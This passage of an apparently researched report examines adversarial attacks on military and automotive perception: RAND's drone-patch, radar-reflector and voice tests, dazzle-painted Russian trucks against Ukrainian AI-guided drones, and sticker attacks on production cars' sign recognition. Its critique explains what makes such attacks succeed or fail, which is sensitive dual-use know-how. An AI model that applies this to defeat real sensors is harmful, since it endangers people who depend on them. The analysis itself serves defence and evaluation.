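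## RAND's study of military feasibility

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an enemy would bother with adversarial attacks in a real operation, which cannot be judged from fooling rates alone. The RAND study, done for the Office of the US Secretary of Defense, concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because they require a lot of knowledge and an enemy has cheaper ways to hide. RAND published the report in December 2022, but the team finished the research in August 2021, so its measurements describe the models and attacks of that time.

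### The search for a hidden asset

The team imagined a near-future conflict in which the US side, Blue, searches for a valuable asset that the enemy, Red, wants to hide. Blue collects camera images, synthetic aperture radar images and signals intelligence (here, intercepted voice messages). Its analysts can look at only a small share, so neural networks search all of it. A fusion system combines the detections from the three sources and decides whether the asset is present. People then check the positive results.

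Red can hide the asset so that Blue's networks miss it, or set up decoys so that the networks report assets that do not exist and waste the analysts' time. The team studied only hiding because its time and resources were limited and the sponsor preferred that focus.

Red is also limited to physical objects and signals. The team excluded network attacks because an intruder who could edit images in Blue's network could also do far more destructive things. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the technical paper on RAND's drone test, allows one exception. If one service collects the images and another processes them, someone who intercepts them in transit could add adversarial noise.

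This reasoning suits an intruder who wants to do damage quickly, but it is weaker for one who wants to stay in the network for months, since removing one vehicle from the images gives Blue no reason to look for a breach. The US National Academies, in *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), called strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) finds cyberattacks on the AI parts of a system often more practical than mathematically optimised inputs, provided the attacker has access. RAND's finding of low risk therefore covers only physical attacks, which may be less dangerous than cyberattacks.

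### How much the attacker needs to know

To measure how much knowledge helps Red, Zhang and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on CIFAR-10. It classified 73% of clean images correctly. Red attacked it with FGSM. When Red lacked the network's parameters, it trained a substitute network and relied on attacks transferring from the substitute to the original.

| What Red knows | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy under attack |
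|---|---|---|
| Architecture and all parameters (white-box) | 65 | 8% |
| Architecture and training data | 63 | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Neither (black-box) | 55 | 18% |

Guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy, so even the black-box attack left Blue's classifier little better than chance. Keeping everything secret raised the classifier's accuracy under attack by only ten points, from 8% to 18%, and the researchers judged both figures low enough to disrupt Blue's operations. That is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that adversarial attacks are impractical partly because they require so much knowledge.

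The team also advises the US military to protect parameters and training data first. The results barely support that priority. Red lost five points without the training data if it knew the architecture, and two if it did not. It lost six points without the architecture if it had the training data, and three if it did not.

The gap is probably wider in the field. CIFAR-10 images are very alike, and the researchers suspect that Red's substitute closely resembled Blue's model. When they blurred Red's training images to imitate a different sensor, Blue's accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%, but a foreign army's images would differ from Blue's in much more than sharpness. Secrecy protected the MSTAR radar classifiers far better, since the SMGAA attack lost most of its success when transferred to other networks.

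To test the best case for Red, the researchers also let it edit every pixel of a stored image, which the scenario rules out. They give no perturbation budget, so readers cannot compare their figures with those for other CIFAR-10 models.

RAND tried two defences on the same classifier. In the first, Blue splits its training data, trains a separate model on each part, and keeps all but one in reserve. If Red steals the parameters of the model in use, Blue swaps it for another, and Red's white-box attack becomes a black-box one. But each model learns from less data. Models trained on a third of the data kept 10% to 12% accuracy under a black-box attack, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all of it, so the defence did more harm than good. In the second, Blue shuffles the pixels of every image in a way that Red cannot easily copy. Red's attacks became much less effective, but Blue's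 own accuracy fell by 20% because this kind of classifier relies on patterns among neighbouring pixels. RAND did not test either defence against an adaptive attack, in which Red knows about the defence.

### Printed patches filmed from a drone

For the camera test, Hartnett and colleagues drove a Jeep around a property in the Californian desert while a drone filmed it in 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). The target was Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector from 2015. They trained versions of it on satellite images, on aerial photographs of cars and on drone footage of a Humvee, and optimised patches against each version with full knowledge of that model. They printed the patches on sheets up to four feet (1.2 metres) square, attached some to the Jeep and laid others along its route.

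The patches worked well when the researchers inserted them into stored images. The larger one cut the Humvee detector's mean average precision (a score from 0 to 1 for locating and naming objects) from 0.71 to 0.02. A random patch of the same size left the score at 0.71.

The two publications describe the printed patches differently. According to Zhang and colleagues, detectors at about 100 feet detected the patched Jeep as two objects, and the effect disappeared at greater heights. Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in which the patches worked as intended. Both accounts can be true if a split detection does not count as success. Neither reports that the patches hid the Jeep from the detectors.

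The printing was probably adequate, because close-up phone photographs of the patches still triggered many false detections. Scale is a more likely cause of the failure. Each pixel in the satellite images covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide represents an object 48 metres wide, but the team printed it 40 times smaller. In one digital check, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect.

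The attack was weak, and the researchers acknowledge most of its weaknesses. The published method randomly varies the patch's size, angle and brightness during optimisation so that the patch still works under those changes. The team varied only size, for only one patch, and saw no improvement. The method is also poorly suited to hiding a vehicle, because it creates false detections inside the patch and suppresses detections of nearby objects. A successful patch on the roof would have produced detections on the Jeep itself. The detectors were weak too. The one trained on satellite images scored 0.05 on its own test set, where the organisers' baseline model had reached about 0.22. Hartnett's team replies that many real users will also adapt ready-made models on a small budget, which is fair, but a test of weak attacks on weak detectors cannot show what a competent enemy could do.

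*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) had already reported a very different result. The team optimised its patches to lower the detector's confidence that a car was present, using images of the same street and car park where it would test them. It photographed the cars from a tenth-floor balcony 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres, both higher than the 100 feet (30 metres) at which RAND's patches lost their effect. With roof patches measuring 1.2 by 0.8 metres, the detector's average confidence fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) lists these figures but credits them to Du's team, so it is not a second physical test. In Woo and Lee's own digital tests, an unoptimised roof patch lowered confidence by 29%, which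 suggests that simply covering the roof explains part of the drop.

Both teams had full knowledge of their detector. Du's team also knew the height, the camera and the scene, whereas RAND's patches had to work from a view they were not designed for. As with corner reflectors, knowing where the sensor will be may matter more than knowing the model.

Tests since then have not settled how large the threat is, and tests on tabletop model vehicles leave out most of what went wrong in the desert. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and took 21 pairs of photographs at distances equivalent to the altitudes in their simulation. None of the decals worked, but with so few attempts the true success rate could be as high as 13.3% (1 − 0.05^(1/21), at 95% confidence), which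 does not rule out the simulated rate of 12.1%. Against a network that labels each pixel, simulated success fell from 69.1% at 19 to 30 metres to 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), by contrast, camouflage film on a 1:18 model vehicle fooled three families of networks 66% to 73% of the time. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100% success rate, but from a handful of images projected onto 3D-printed scenes.

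Two of RAND's extrapolations from the drone test go too far. Zhang and colleagues estimate that Red would need patches at least the size of football fields to deceive distant surveillance aircraft. But a patch's effect on a detector depends on its size in pixels, and a distant camera has a longer lens. An image clear enough to recognise a vehicle also shows a pattern covering its roof, if only coarsely.

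They also calculate that a patch with a 99% success rate would fail once every 3.3 seconds in video at 30 frames per second, often enough for Blue to follow the vehicle. They note that this assumes errors in different frames are unrelated. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so failures to detect the vehicle would tend to come in long runs. A tracker that discards objects seen in only one frame would also discard the rare correct detections.

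### Corner reflectors and disguised voices

For radar, the team pasted MSTAR vehicles into larger radar scenes and trained a detector that reached a mean average precision of 57%. Placing a simulated one-foot-wide corner reflector at the centre of each vehicle lowered this to 32%, while placing reflectors at random in the scene had no effect. After retraining on images with centred reflectors, the detector recovered to 56%. The researchers add that bright spots attract attention, so Blue might send a camera for a closer look. A transmitter that imitates echoes could deceive radar analysts as well as software, in which case Red would not need to target the neural network.

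Retraining worked against the one reflector layout that the detector was trained on. An enemy could move the reflectors, and later simulations of optimised layouts make this a more serious possibility than it seemed in 2021. The team also simulated reflections in the Ku-band, which is higher in frequency than the X-band used to record the vehicles.

In the signals intelligence case, Red wants to disguise a voice message so that Blue's software cannot identify the speaker or transcribe the words, but Red's own listener can still understand it. The team used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which adds noise too faint for a listener to notice, to make software transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward".

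RAND's researchers then compared the Carlini-Wagner attack with ordinary ways of degrading a recording, using Mandarin clips from 100 speakers. The identification software named the right speaker 82% of the time on clean clips, 75% on quieter clips and 70% on clips altered by the attack. Accuracy fell to 56% with added static and to 32% with a lower sampling rate. Lowering the sampling rate by only 10%, which listeners did not notice, was enough to reduce accuracy seriously.

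This is the report's only measured comparison between an adversarial attack and a crude alternative, and the crude alternative worked better. The comparison was uneven because the Carlini-Wagner attack targets transcription, but the researchers scored it on speaker identification. Stored clips with static or a lower sampling rate were also easy to detect statistically, while the adversarial clips were much harder to distinguish from clean speech.

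The adversarial noise did not survive being played into a microphone and sent by radio, but the team still saw the risk growing fastest in voice. It cited a newer attack, FAKEBOB, that needs only the target's outputs and succeeded 70% to 100% of the time over the air, although researchers usually test such attacks in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. The reassuring conclusion for cameras and radar was already less secure for audio in 2021.

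### Combining the sensors

A printed patch that deceives a camera should not affect a radar or a radio receiver, so Zhang and colleagues recommend sensor fusion as a defence. The simplest method is a majority vote, but it becomes much less reliable if one sensor is blinded. Suppose each of three sensors detects the asset 80% of the time, independently of the others. At least two will then detect it 89.6% of the time. If Red blinds one sensor, both of the others must detect the asset, and the rate falls to 64%. If Blue instead reacted to any single detection, the rate would be 96% even with one sensor blinded. But if each sensor raises a false alarm on 5% of empty scenes, this rule gives false alarms on 14.3% of them, compared with 0.7% under a majority vote.

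RAND's evidence on sensor fusion comes from an accident that involved no attacker. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across the road at night. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, its software reclassified her at least six times, each time erasing the record of her earlier positions. It also assumed that any object classed as "other" would stay still. The software therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

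The researchers conclude that several sensors can fail on the same unusual object, which would defeat a majority vote among them. They suggest that a better system would track each object over time and keep its history even when the classification changes. The advice is sensible, but the team never ran an adversarial attack against a sensor fusion system, so the report does not measure how much protection fusion gives.

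*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) later simulated explosive drone boats approaching a port watched by cameras and radar. Digitally applied hull patches hid the boats from the camera in at most 29% of attempts, and in 420 attempts none made the camera label a hostile boat as harmless. Sensor fusion might catch a hidden boat, because a simple check can raise an alarm when radar tracks a boat that the camera does not report. A drone boat disguised as a fishing boat passes this check because the camera does report it.

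Reifschneider therefore also checks whether a boat moves as its apparent type normally would. One check, on how fast a boat approaches the port, flagged 94% to 95% of simulated direct attacks at 15 to 20 knots by boats the camera had labelled recreational. Together, this check and a separate one on speed also flagged 12.3% of genuine recreational traffic. The tracks came from ships' transponders, not radar.

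### Cheaper concealment, decoys and human review

RAND's strongest argument is that Red has easier ways to hide. A shed or a camouflage net also deceives people, works from many angles and requires no knowledge of Blue's detector. But Zhang and colleagues give no prices, and the drone test did not include nets or ordinary camouflage paint. Reifschneider's study supports the argument only indirectly, because it assumes that a disguised boat will fool the camera.

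The argument is also weaker for moving vehicles, which cannot drive under a net. RAND's team considered patches infeasible for them because of the size required, but Du's roof patches lowered the detector's confidence in moving cars, viewed from 40 metres up, to about a third of its normal level.

Human review protects Blue less than the scenario suggests, because Blue's analysts check only positive detections. If Red hides the asset, nobody looks at the image. Review protects Blue mainly against decoys, which the study left out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks that cause missed detections are hard for Blue to discover.

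Leaving out decoys matters because Red may do better by flooding Blue with false detections than by hiding. The patches in the drone test were good at producing false detections in stored images, and Blue has few analysts to check such detections. Finabel (2025), an organisation of European armies, cites US military studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which camouflage and deception greatly reduced correct attacks on targets, particularly when they included decoys. A more recent RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), includes deception in its list of what the US military should use AI for. Decoys do have a drawback for Red, because each one Blue discovers becomes a training example. Still, a conclusion about hiding cannot support a general claim that adversarial attacks pose little military risk.

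### The lesson from electronic warfare

Zhang and colleagues expect some attacks to succeed and compare this with electronic warfare in the Second World War. The Allies and the Axis kept introducing radio and radar devices and finding ways to defeat each other's. The advantage went to the side that was quickest to notice that a device no longer worked, withdraw it and replace it.

RAND's team estimates that, for AI, developing a countermeasure would take days to weeks, installing new software would take hours, and training staff would take weeks. Its radar experiment illustrates how retraining can remove a known weakness. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), the engineer Todd Humphreys applies the same reasoning to vehicle paint in the war in Ukraine. He expects any paint scheme to work only briefly, until the other side retrains its classifier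 on thousands of images of it.

In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, Kunertova (2026) also places military AI in this older contest. She argues that AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability but leaves more room for human error and miscalculation, and that winning will depend on controlling the electromagnetic spectrum.

The comparison is least convincing for noticing an attack. The operator of a jammed radar can often see that something is wrong, but a vehicle missing from a list of detections leaves no such sign. RAND's team gives no fixed estimate for this step, which it says depends on luck, statistical alerts and the frequency of spot checks. Fast retraining does not help Blue until someone looks at images in which the software found nothing.

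## Painted trucks and AI-guided drones in Ukraine

In late May 2026, photographs began to circulate showing Russian military trucks painted in bold black-and-white patterns. The trucks carry supplies along roads where Ukraine hunts them with drones that use machine vision, and the paint appears to be an attempt to deceive the drones' software. The painters probably know very little about that software, and nothing suggests that they computed the patterns.

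### The photographs and the drones

Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026) includes a social media post of 29 May about a KamAZ truck with zebra stripes. Three days later, Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, described two patterns on KamAZ and Ural trucks, one of broadly straight lines and one of leaf-like swirls. Both cover most of the outside, including the wheels and tyres. The patterns may come from different workshops, since both were in circulation within days of the first post, although the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL took the swirls as a possible sign that the patterns were already evolving. The number of painted trucks is unknown. Observers have inferred the paint's purpose from its look and timing, and neither Newdick nor RFE/RL quotes a Russian official on it.

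The Ukrainian defence ministry has described its AI-guided drones in general terms, without giving error rates. *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (Konyk, 2026) reports that Russian jamming can disrupt satellite navigation more than 50 kilometres behind the front, so the drones find their position by comparing camera images with stored satellite pictures. Their software also recognises the silhouettes of military equipment and locks on to a target. *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) adds that an operator flies the drone to a chosen area, where the software takes over for the final approach.

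The best known of these drones is the Hornet, a small fixed-wing aircraft made of polystyrene that explodes on its target. The US company Perennial Autonomy makes it, and each one reportedly costs $6,000. *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026) includes an interview with an Azov corps officer whose unit modifies Hornets and other drones to reach up to 250 kilometres instead of 50. The corps first used the modified drones in combat in January or February 2026, so the paint appeared about four months later. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets within three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting.

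### Why paint might work without any calculation

Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy explained to RFE/RL that a detector learns for itself which colours, textures and shapes go with each label. For Russian trucks, the obvious cues include dark green paint and the letter Z. A truck covered in stripes lacks some of these cues and has others that were absent from the training data, which makes it an out-of-distribution input. Todd Humphreys, the Texas engineer who expects each paint scheme to work only briefly, gives the same explanation in UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026). Both men reason from how such networks learn, and neither reports a test of the paint.

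A detector gives each candidate object a score and reports only those above a threshold. Stripes that moderately lower a truck's score may therefore be enough to keep it off the operator's screen, even if they do not make it look like something else.

In the earlier example of a linear classifier, aimed changes moved the score 128 times as far as random changes of the same size. Random changes would therefore have to span about half the full brightness range to match an aimed change of one brightness step per pixel. White paint over dark green is a change of roughly that size. The painters don't calculate their patterns, but they have no perturbation budget, so they can compensate with larger changes. However, a random change is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so the painters can expect an advantage only because the paint covers features that the detector probably uses.

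RAND tested unoptimised patches on stored images, as did Woo and Lee. The results were mixed, but the patches covered far less of the vehicle than the Russian paint does.

Some Ukrainian experts dismiss the idea altogether. The Royal Navy introduced "dazzle" patterns in 1917 to make it harder for German submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed. In UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны*, the experts argue that the method suited large ships at long distances and makes practically no sense against algorithms, which work on other principles. Algorithms do work differently, but even if the stripes fail to obscure a truck's course and speed, they could still make it unfamiliar to a neural network.

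### Paint and computed patches

To make an adversarial patch, an attacker needs a model to optimise it against. Shumlianskyi (2026) writes in *American Hornet* that Russia has collected plenty of Hornet wreckage, but Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that a Hornet the Russians took apart lacked the software that makes it work. Russian engineers could still optimise a patch on public detectors and hope that it transfers to the Hornet's model, though they would have no easy way to check. The paint relies on a much weaker assumption, that the drone's training images contained few or no striped trucks.

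Paint is also cheap, even compared with the sheds and nets that RAND considered easier than adversarial attacks. A crew can apply it without computers, large printers or trial flights. It covers the whole truck, so it avoids most of the limits on a patch's size and can be seen from every side. This matters against a drone that usually flies at about 200 metres, the height given by a Russian military blogger in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

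The two methods also stop working for different reasons. A patch exploits the parameters of particular models, so a routine software update may weaken it even if nobody has noticed the patch. Paint can keep working through many such updates, as long as the new training images still leave out trucks painted this way. Once the images include enough of these trucks, the same stripes may help the detector. The crew can then paint a new pattern, whereas a patch's designer has to repeat the optimisation against the updated model.

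Press coverage often blurs this distinction. An *Economist* article that Infobae published in Spanish compares the trucks to a plastic turtle from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that a classifier labelled as a rifle. The turtle's makers had optimised its shell pattern to produce that error, but the trucks' painters have done nothing comparable.

### Tyres on bombers and Marines in a box

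Russia had tried something similar with aircraft, laying old tyres on the wings and fuselages of parked bombers from about August 2023. Observers suspected that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that match camera images against stored pictures. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. Newdick treats this as confirmation of the tyres' purpose. Libertad Digital goes further, reporting that Moore confirmed the tyres had confused the models in Ukrainian cruise missiles. Moore's quoted remark is about computer vision models in general and includes no figures for any weapon.

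A US test is better documented. The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes it in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA's Squad X programme was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad in a city. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* reports that Marines spent six days walking in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to touch the robot carrying the system without being detected. According to Business Insider, the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle.

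DARPA's Phil Root told Scharre that the system detected none of the eight Marines. Two somersaulted for 300 metres (300 yards in WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023)), two others crept up under a cardboard box, giggling, and one walked behind the branches of a fir tree.

The somersaults are the clearest example of an out-of-distribution input, because the Marines were in plain view but moved in a way the system had not seen. The box and the branches also hid the Marines, so even a better trained detector might have missed them, although a human guard would surely have been suspicious of a moving box. The Marines did not know the model's parameters, but unlike Russian truck crews, they had supplied the training data and knew exactly what it left out.

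Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not represent what AI could do in 2023, let alone now. The test was also a game played on a single day, and the published accounts give neither a false-alarm rate nor a comparison with Marines who walked up normally. The test shows that people can find gaps in a detector's training without mathematics, but it cannot be used to estimate how often striped paint would work.

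### Heat, visibility and retraining

The most common objection to the paint is that it doesn't hide heat. A thermal camera records infrared radiation from a warm engine, and at longer wavelengths black and white paint may look much the same. The Ukrainian ministry says its software compares an object's geometry, surface and engine heat to separate real equipment from decoys. Paint directly alters only the surface. The trade publication Defense Express, quoted in Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), says an operator using a thermal camera might not notice the stripes.

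The objection applies strongly to drones that carry such a camera, but Rozouvan describes the Hornet's tracking system only as optical. An analyst commenting in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says the effect depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, how the drone combines its cameras, and whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

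The stripes also make a truck far more conspicuous to people. Newdick therefore argues that they are useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a drone's camera. He presumes the aim is to escape notice while the software searches alone. This limits their use, because *The Economist* reports that human pilots still fly most combat drones. The limit matters less for the Hornet, because one operator might oversee several at once and look closely only at what the software flags. Once the operator has picked out a truck, the stripes probably give little protection, because the drone then only has to follow it.

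Retraining is the most complete answer, and its speed depends partly on how many trucks Russia paints. Striping more trucks protects more of them, but also gives Ukrainian drones more chances to collect training images over the supply roads. Newdick notes that developers can also train detectors on simulated trucks painted in any number of patterns. He doubts that this would work against an endless variety of designs, and cites Moore's concern that programmers could spend a great deal of time on the problem only for a new pattern to undo their work. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that both sides were continuously adapting and declined to give specifics.

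There is no known public measurement of the paint's effect. On 9 June, Altman published the Azov officer's judgement that Russia had no effective way to protect its supplies, but the officer was speaking mainly of nets and of men with shotguns posted every 50 metres. He also had good reason to sound confident. Footage of a drone hitting a striped truck would show only that the paint sometimes fails, because there is no strike to film when a drone fails to detect a truck. A proper measurement would compare how often the same software detects painted and unpainted trucks on the same roads. Ukraine may have the recordings to do this, but publishing the result would show Russia which patterns work.

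### Missed trucks and civilian vehicles

The paint is meant to make a drone's detector miss military trucks, but Ukraine's response to it could lead the detector to select civilian vehicles. RFE/RL notes that military and civilian vehicles share the roads in question, and KamAZ and Ural also build trucks for civilian customers.

Suppose that 1,000 vehicles use a road, 100 of them military. The detector selects 90% of ordinary military trucks and 1% of civilian vehicles. Russia then paints 40 of its trucks, and the detector selects only 30% of those. Ukraine adjusts the detector to select 80% of the painted trucks, but it now also selects 3% of civilian vehicles. These numbers are invented for illustration.

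| Situation | Military trucks selected | Civilian vehicles selected | Civilian share of selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No paint | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| 40 trucks painted | 66 | 9 | 12% |
| Detector adjusted | 86 | 27 | 24% |

The adjustment correctly identifies 20 more military trucks but also mistakes 18 more civilian vehicles for military ones. Because most traffic is civilian, even a small rise in the false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms.

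Whether the rate would rise depends on how Ukraine changes the detector. Lowering the threshold makes it flag more objects of every kind. Training on many random patterns teaches the network to ignore paint and rely on shape, which a military KamAZ largely shares with a civilian one. Relying more on heat has the same drawback, since a civilian engine is just as warm. De Cubber warned against this kind of overreach, saying that a detector trained on military buses should not generalise to school buses.

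Training a detector on the stripes themselves could have the opposite effect. Newdick suggests that drones could learn to search for the patterns, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. A detector that treats stripes as a sign of a Russian truck might mistake fewer civilian vehicles for military ones. It could still misidentify a lorry with bold advertising or one parked in the broken shade of trees, so its developers would need to test it on ordinary civilian traffic as well as painted trucks.

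Human approval is supposed to catch such errors before a strike. Brave1's spokesperson told RFE/RL that strikes are "always authorized by a human" and that AI may help with parts of the process. The Azov officer, however, told Altman that the software can find, recognise and attack a target without an operator, but that his corps' policy reserves the decision for a person. By his account, the safeguard is a policy that could be relaxed. It also depends on how well the operator can see the vehicle and how long they have to study it. As in RAND's scenario, human approval doesn't help when the software fails to detect a truck.

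Russia has used drones without this safeguard. On 6 July 2026, one exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), citing *The New York Times*, describes these as the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a targeting system. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, operators sent the drone to the area, where it picked its own target, most likely propane tanks. Investigators noted that recovered drones of this kind had no communication antennas, which would leave an operator no way to intervene. The software may have recognised the tanks correctly, in which case better recognition would not have prevented the deaths.

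### Decoys for machines

Russia also uses decoys. It has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete, and it sends unarmed drones along with armed ones. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes two types of unarmed drone, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Each carries a Luneburg lens, which returns a strong radar echo, so that a cheap airframe resembles an armed Shahed drone on radar. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones in Russian swarms.

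Maurin, who served in Ukraine and founded a company that develops decoys, argues that armies should now try to deceive the whole automated chain of sensors, classifiers and decisions as well as the enemy commander. The US Army is moving in a similar direction and has made deception a primary task for its uncrewed vehicles, Trevithick (2026) reports in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*. Maurin presents the effect on classifiers as his own proposal, not an observed result. His battlefield evidence is a fake radio call that deceived Russian soldiers and involved no classifier.

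He expects decoys to follow the same cycle as paint and lose their effect on systems trained on confirmed examples. Even then, he suggests, a decoy may take up an analyst's attention before someone rejects it. That would strain the safeguard Brave1 describes, because an operator who must approve every strike has to examine the false targets too.

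## Car cameras, car radar and sensor fusion

Cars use cameras and radar to recognise and locate objects, as do the military systems described so far. Researchers can buy or rent the cars, so this is one of the few areas where they have tried published attacks on systems already in service.

### Stop-sign stickers and production cars

In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues showed that printed stickers on a stop sign could keep a neural network from recognising it. Their attack, RP2, targeted research models, not the software of any car on sale. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier, using altered speed limit signs made without access to the car's software. Researchers tested two later attacks, from 2022 and 2024, on one car model each.

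Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test, rebuilding RP2 and two other published attacks and trying them on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They presented the results at the NDSS security conference in 2025 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They list five candidate cars (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but, under an agreement with the manufacturers, do not reveal which four they tested.

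The attacker in this test cannot see inside the car's software, so the researchers optimised the stickers on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. One car recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed limit signs, and one recognises both. That gives five pairs of car and sign type, or 30 combinations with three attacks and two detectors. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times, at 5 mph (8 km/h), on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed it.

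The attacks failed in every run for 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in every run for the other two, which both involved a stop sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. The published rates also poorly predicted which attack would work. RP2 transferred 18.9% of the time in its original tests, yet one version of it hid the stop sign from the vulnerable car in all three runs. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars.

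Risk varies by car model, so the 6.67% average does not describe the risk to any particular driver. Owners of the vulnerable model face two sticker designs that worked every time, and an attacker who rents the same model can check a design before using it. With only three runs, even three failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 63% (1 − 0.05^(1/3)). The low speed probably also helped the cars by giving their cameras far more chances to detect the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign at 5 mph, but less than four seconds at 30 mph.

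Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold under five candidate brands, but the team tested only one model from each of four brands. Two models of the same brand may well use different software, so 33.2% is hard to defend as a minimum.

### A car's memory of signs

While looking for the cause of the low success rate, the researchers found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears from view. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. An ordinary object tracker drops a lost object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position. The design suits normal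 driving, because a stop sign still applies when a lorry hides it.

This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. To hide a sign, the attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. A fake sign has to be detected only once. If the car has n independent chances and the attack works with probability p at each, the success rates are

hiding: pⁿ, and faking: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

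With five chances and p = 0.5, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and a faking attack 97%. A conventional evaluation, which averages over frames, would give both 50%. Neighbouring frames are very alike, so the chances are not independent and the real gap is smaller than this. Still, when Wang and colleagues rescored earlier hiding attacks to allow for the memory, some with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

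Memory cannot fully explain why attacks fail on real cars. The car that did not keep signs in memory resisted every attack, and the car that was fooled did keep stop signs in memory. Differences between the public detectors and the cars' own models probably matter at least as much. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor, and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

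The road test covered only attacks that hide signs, so the attack that memory should make easier remains untested on these four cars. The test also checked only what the dashboard displayed. A speed limit missing from the display matters little to an attentive driver, but the same error could be serious in a car that sets its speed from the signs it reads.

### How car radar measures range and speed

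A car radar usually transmits at 76 to 81 GHz, where the wavelength is about four millimetres. It sends a continuous wave whose frequency rises steadily for tens of microseconds, then starts again. Each sweep is called a chirp, and the method is called frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radar.

By the time an echo returns, the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency. The gap between the outgoing and incoming frequencies is therefore a measure of the delay, and so of the distance:

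d = c · f / (2S).

Here f is the frequency gap, S is the rate at which the frequency rises, and c is the speed of light. If the frequency rises by 20 MHz per microsecond, an echo from a car 60 metres away takes 0.4 microseconds to return, by which time the transmitter is 8 MHz higher. An echo from 30 metres gives a gap of 4 MHz. The radar can separate objects at different distances by splitting the mixed signal into its frequencies. A wider sweep can distinguish objects that are closer together, down to about four centimetres apart for a 4 GHz sweep.

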